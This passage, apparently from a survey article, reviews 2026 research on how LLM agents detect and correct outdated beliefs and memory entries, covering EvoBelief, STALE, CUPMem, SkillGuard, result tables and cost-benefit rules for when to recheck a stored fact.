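Letting a rule guide actions after a single supporting case made almost no difference (68.3%), which Wang and colleagues report as a null result for the approval requirement. This is what we would expect from the sampling bound, since MiniGrid is deterministic. The requirement might matter much more in a noisy environment. The researchers didn't report a version that kept using contradicted rules, which would have measured how much retiring them helps.

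### Correcting what the model already believes

EvoBelief starts with an empty store, so these experiments mostly show it correcting the model's built-in knowledge. In ALFWorld it learned only eight to ten rules, about actions such as taking, opening, heating and cooling. It learned them from ordinary play, without special experiments. The table shows success on 134 tasks. The memory here consists of individual state changes from earlier episodes.

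| | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 with memory | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in knowledge only | 42.5% | 57.5% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| WorldEvolver | 35.1% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 72.4% |
| EvoBelief | 66.4% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 76.9% |

Once the agent had the rules, adding memory improved its success by only about one to two points. The rules and memory apparently supply much of the same information. EvoBelief's 4.5-point lead over WorldEvolver with GPT-5.4 and memory could be due to chance ($p = 0.36$).

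Reactor Lab, one of the paper's smaller tests, comes closer to using inherited knowledge. The agent has to tune a simulated reactor to a frequency that depends on some property of a crystal. In one instance the frequency was about 105 times the temperature reading plus 96, and in another it was about 99 times the density plus 102. EvoBelief with GPT-5.4 worked out the local formula by experiment and completed 10 of 12 ordinary instances and 7 of 12 harder ones. No other method completed any.

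When the researchers gave the agent a formula learned elsewhere and allowed no experiments, it identified the right property but never the right numbers, and completed none of ten instances. The old formula was still useful for identifying what to measure. An agent that started with it and could also experiment might need fewer measurements, but the paper reports no such test.

### A counterexample that wasn't one

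A test can also make an agent discard something true. An early version of EvoBelief had to find out which soil nutrients made seeds grow. It found a correct rule, applied the nutrients and saw nothing grow, so it retired the rule. But growth also required a seed in the soil, and the agent couldn't see whether a patch contained one. Wrongly retiring the rule was one of three faults in this version, which completed none of its six trial instances.

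The revised version counted the absence of a plant as evidence only after the agent had planted a seed, added the nutrients and waited long enough. It completed 75% of the ordinary new instances and 83% of the harder ones. The old criterion would have counted 35 observations in that test as counterexamples too early.

The ALFWorld message "Nothing happens" is ambiguous in the same way. It contradicts the cooling rule only if the agent was holding the mug at the open fridge. An agent that can't confirm those conditions should treat the result as inconclusive.

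### Do models notice by themselves?

GLOVE and EvoBelief leave much of the checking to a program. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice on their own that a stored fact is out of date. Its 400 cases concern users' circumstances, not environments. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg, without referring to cycling.

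The researchers used three prompts for each case. One asked whether the old fact still held. Another assumed that it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third was an ordinary request that depended on the change, such as planning this week's commute. The table averages the results over changes that directly replace the old fact and changes that affect it indirectly.

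| | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| CUPMem with GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, but usually accepted the same fact when a question assumed it. The second result may be more relevant to agents, because a retrieved entry also presents old information as if it were current. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so newer models may do better.

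LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the newer information for 77.5% of the direct and false-assumption questions. Even when it had retrieved that information, it answered 99% of the false-assumption questions incorrectly.

CUPMem, the researchers' own system, checks old entries when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. It marks each affected entry as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although GPT-4o-mini still handled ordinary requests much worse than Gemini. CUPMem needs a prewritten list of the areas of life that a change could affect.

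Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable, so a perfect score is not necessarily the right target. In one case, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The benchmark's answer is that the user has moved, but they might just be travelling.

### Should the old entry stay in view?

An outdated entry can mislead a model even when the model also sees the correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. When one statement gave the current answer and the other three were unrelated, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one of the unrelated statements with an outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

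The outdated statements were often true in the real world and the newer ones were invented, so built-in knowledge may explain part of the drop. The drop is still a good reason to keep a failed entry out of the prompt, as GLOVE and EvoBelief do.

An agent can keep a failed entry out of the prompt without deleting it. Environments sometimes change back, as with the hole in FrozenLake, and an archived entry could be useful again. Other entries may also depend on the one that failed. If a website drops guest checkout, for example, a stored plan that uses guest checkout needs checking too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, follow the links between entries and mark dependent ones for review. Without this step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, though the difference could be chance. The researchers supplied the links by hand.

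### When is a test worth its cost?

Tests can use a large share of an agent's actions. In WebShop, adding GLOVE to MemoryBank made little difference to the number of interactions before the environment changed (118 compared with 116), but roughly doubled it after the first change and tripled it after the second. EvoBelief used about 4 of its 24 steps per MiniGrid episode for experiments, and in Reactor Lab it could use up to 208 of its 320 actions for them.

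A simple rule helps to decide when to check. Suppose an entry is outdated with probability $q$, acting on an outdated entry costs $L$ steps, and a check costs $c$ steps and gives a certain answer. Checking is worthwhile if

$$qL > c$$

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that the need for a check depends on the planned action as well as the stored entry. If an entry has a 10% chance of being outdated and checking it takes one step, a tip that could waste two steps isn't worth checking, but a command that could destroy 500 steps of work is well worth checking. If the stakes are high and the agent can't check, it should decline to act.

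The probability $q$ also grows with time. *ERRAND* (2026) models a fact that can stop being true and later become true again:

$$q(t + \Delta) = q_\infty + (q(t) - q_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the number of steps since time $t$, $q_\infty$ is the long-run chance that the fact doesn't hold, and $\kappa$ is how quickly old information loses its value. If $q_\infty = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, a fact the agent has just confirmed will have a 20% chance of being outdated after about 51 steps. If a mistake wastes five steps and a check takes one, the agent should recheck the fact before using it after that point.

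An agent tests the facts it uses regularly just by using them. Entries about less familiar parts of the environment can become outdated without the agent noticing until a new task needs them. The agent also can't tell from an entry's text that it is outdated. In the experiment in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an entry reads the same whether or not a newer record has replaced its source, and the agent can find out only by using one of its few checks on that entry.

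In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) choose which beliefs to check by adding four scores: how important the belief is to the task, how much the next action depends on it, how long ago the agent checked it, and the model's reported uncertainty about it. The last score is the least reliable, because a model can be confident about something false, so they also define a version that uses only the first two. They mainly measure the accuracy of the agent's final beliefs, which differs from task success because every check uses a step that could have gone toward the task.

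### Dangerous tests and rare conditions

Some actions are too risky to test by trying. In ScienceWorld, a wrong "focus on" command can end the task at once, so the agent would only learn that an entry was wrong by failing the task. Checking the entry's assumptions without carrying out its procedure is safer.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a system that lists what a stored skill needs from its environment, such as a particular package or service, and checks whether those conditions still hold. With the best model, it found 76% of known problems, and every problem it reported in that test was real. Knowing which assumption had failed also raised the success rate of a single repair attempt from 10% to 78%.

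Such checks can't reveal a change that appears only when the agent acts, like the reversed controls in ARC-AGI-3. A trial in a separate copy of the environment could reveal it, if one exists and behaves like the original. When an action is irreversible and no such copy is available, Yin and Du recommend human approval, and Wang and colleagues suggest either approval or explicit limits on risk.

Rare conditions are hard to test even when the tests are harmless. If a condition occurs in 2% of episodes, an agent that needs two supporting cases will wait 100 episodes on average, and the environment may change again before then. GLOVE has a similar difficulty because it starts a test only after repeated surprises in the same state.

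Requiring independent support can also delay an agent's acceptance of a correct warning. Suppose a manual says not to restart a server on the last day of the month because a backup is running. An agent that follows the warning gathers no evidence for it, because it never sees what a restart would do. If the agent needs two supporting cases of its own before it accepts the warning, it may have to ruin two backups to get them.
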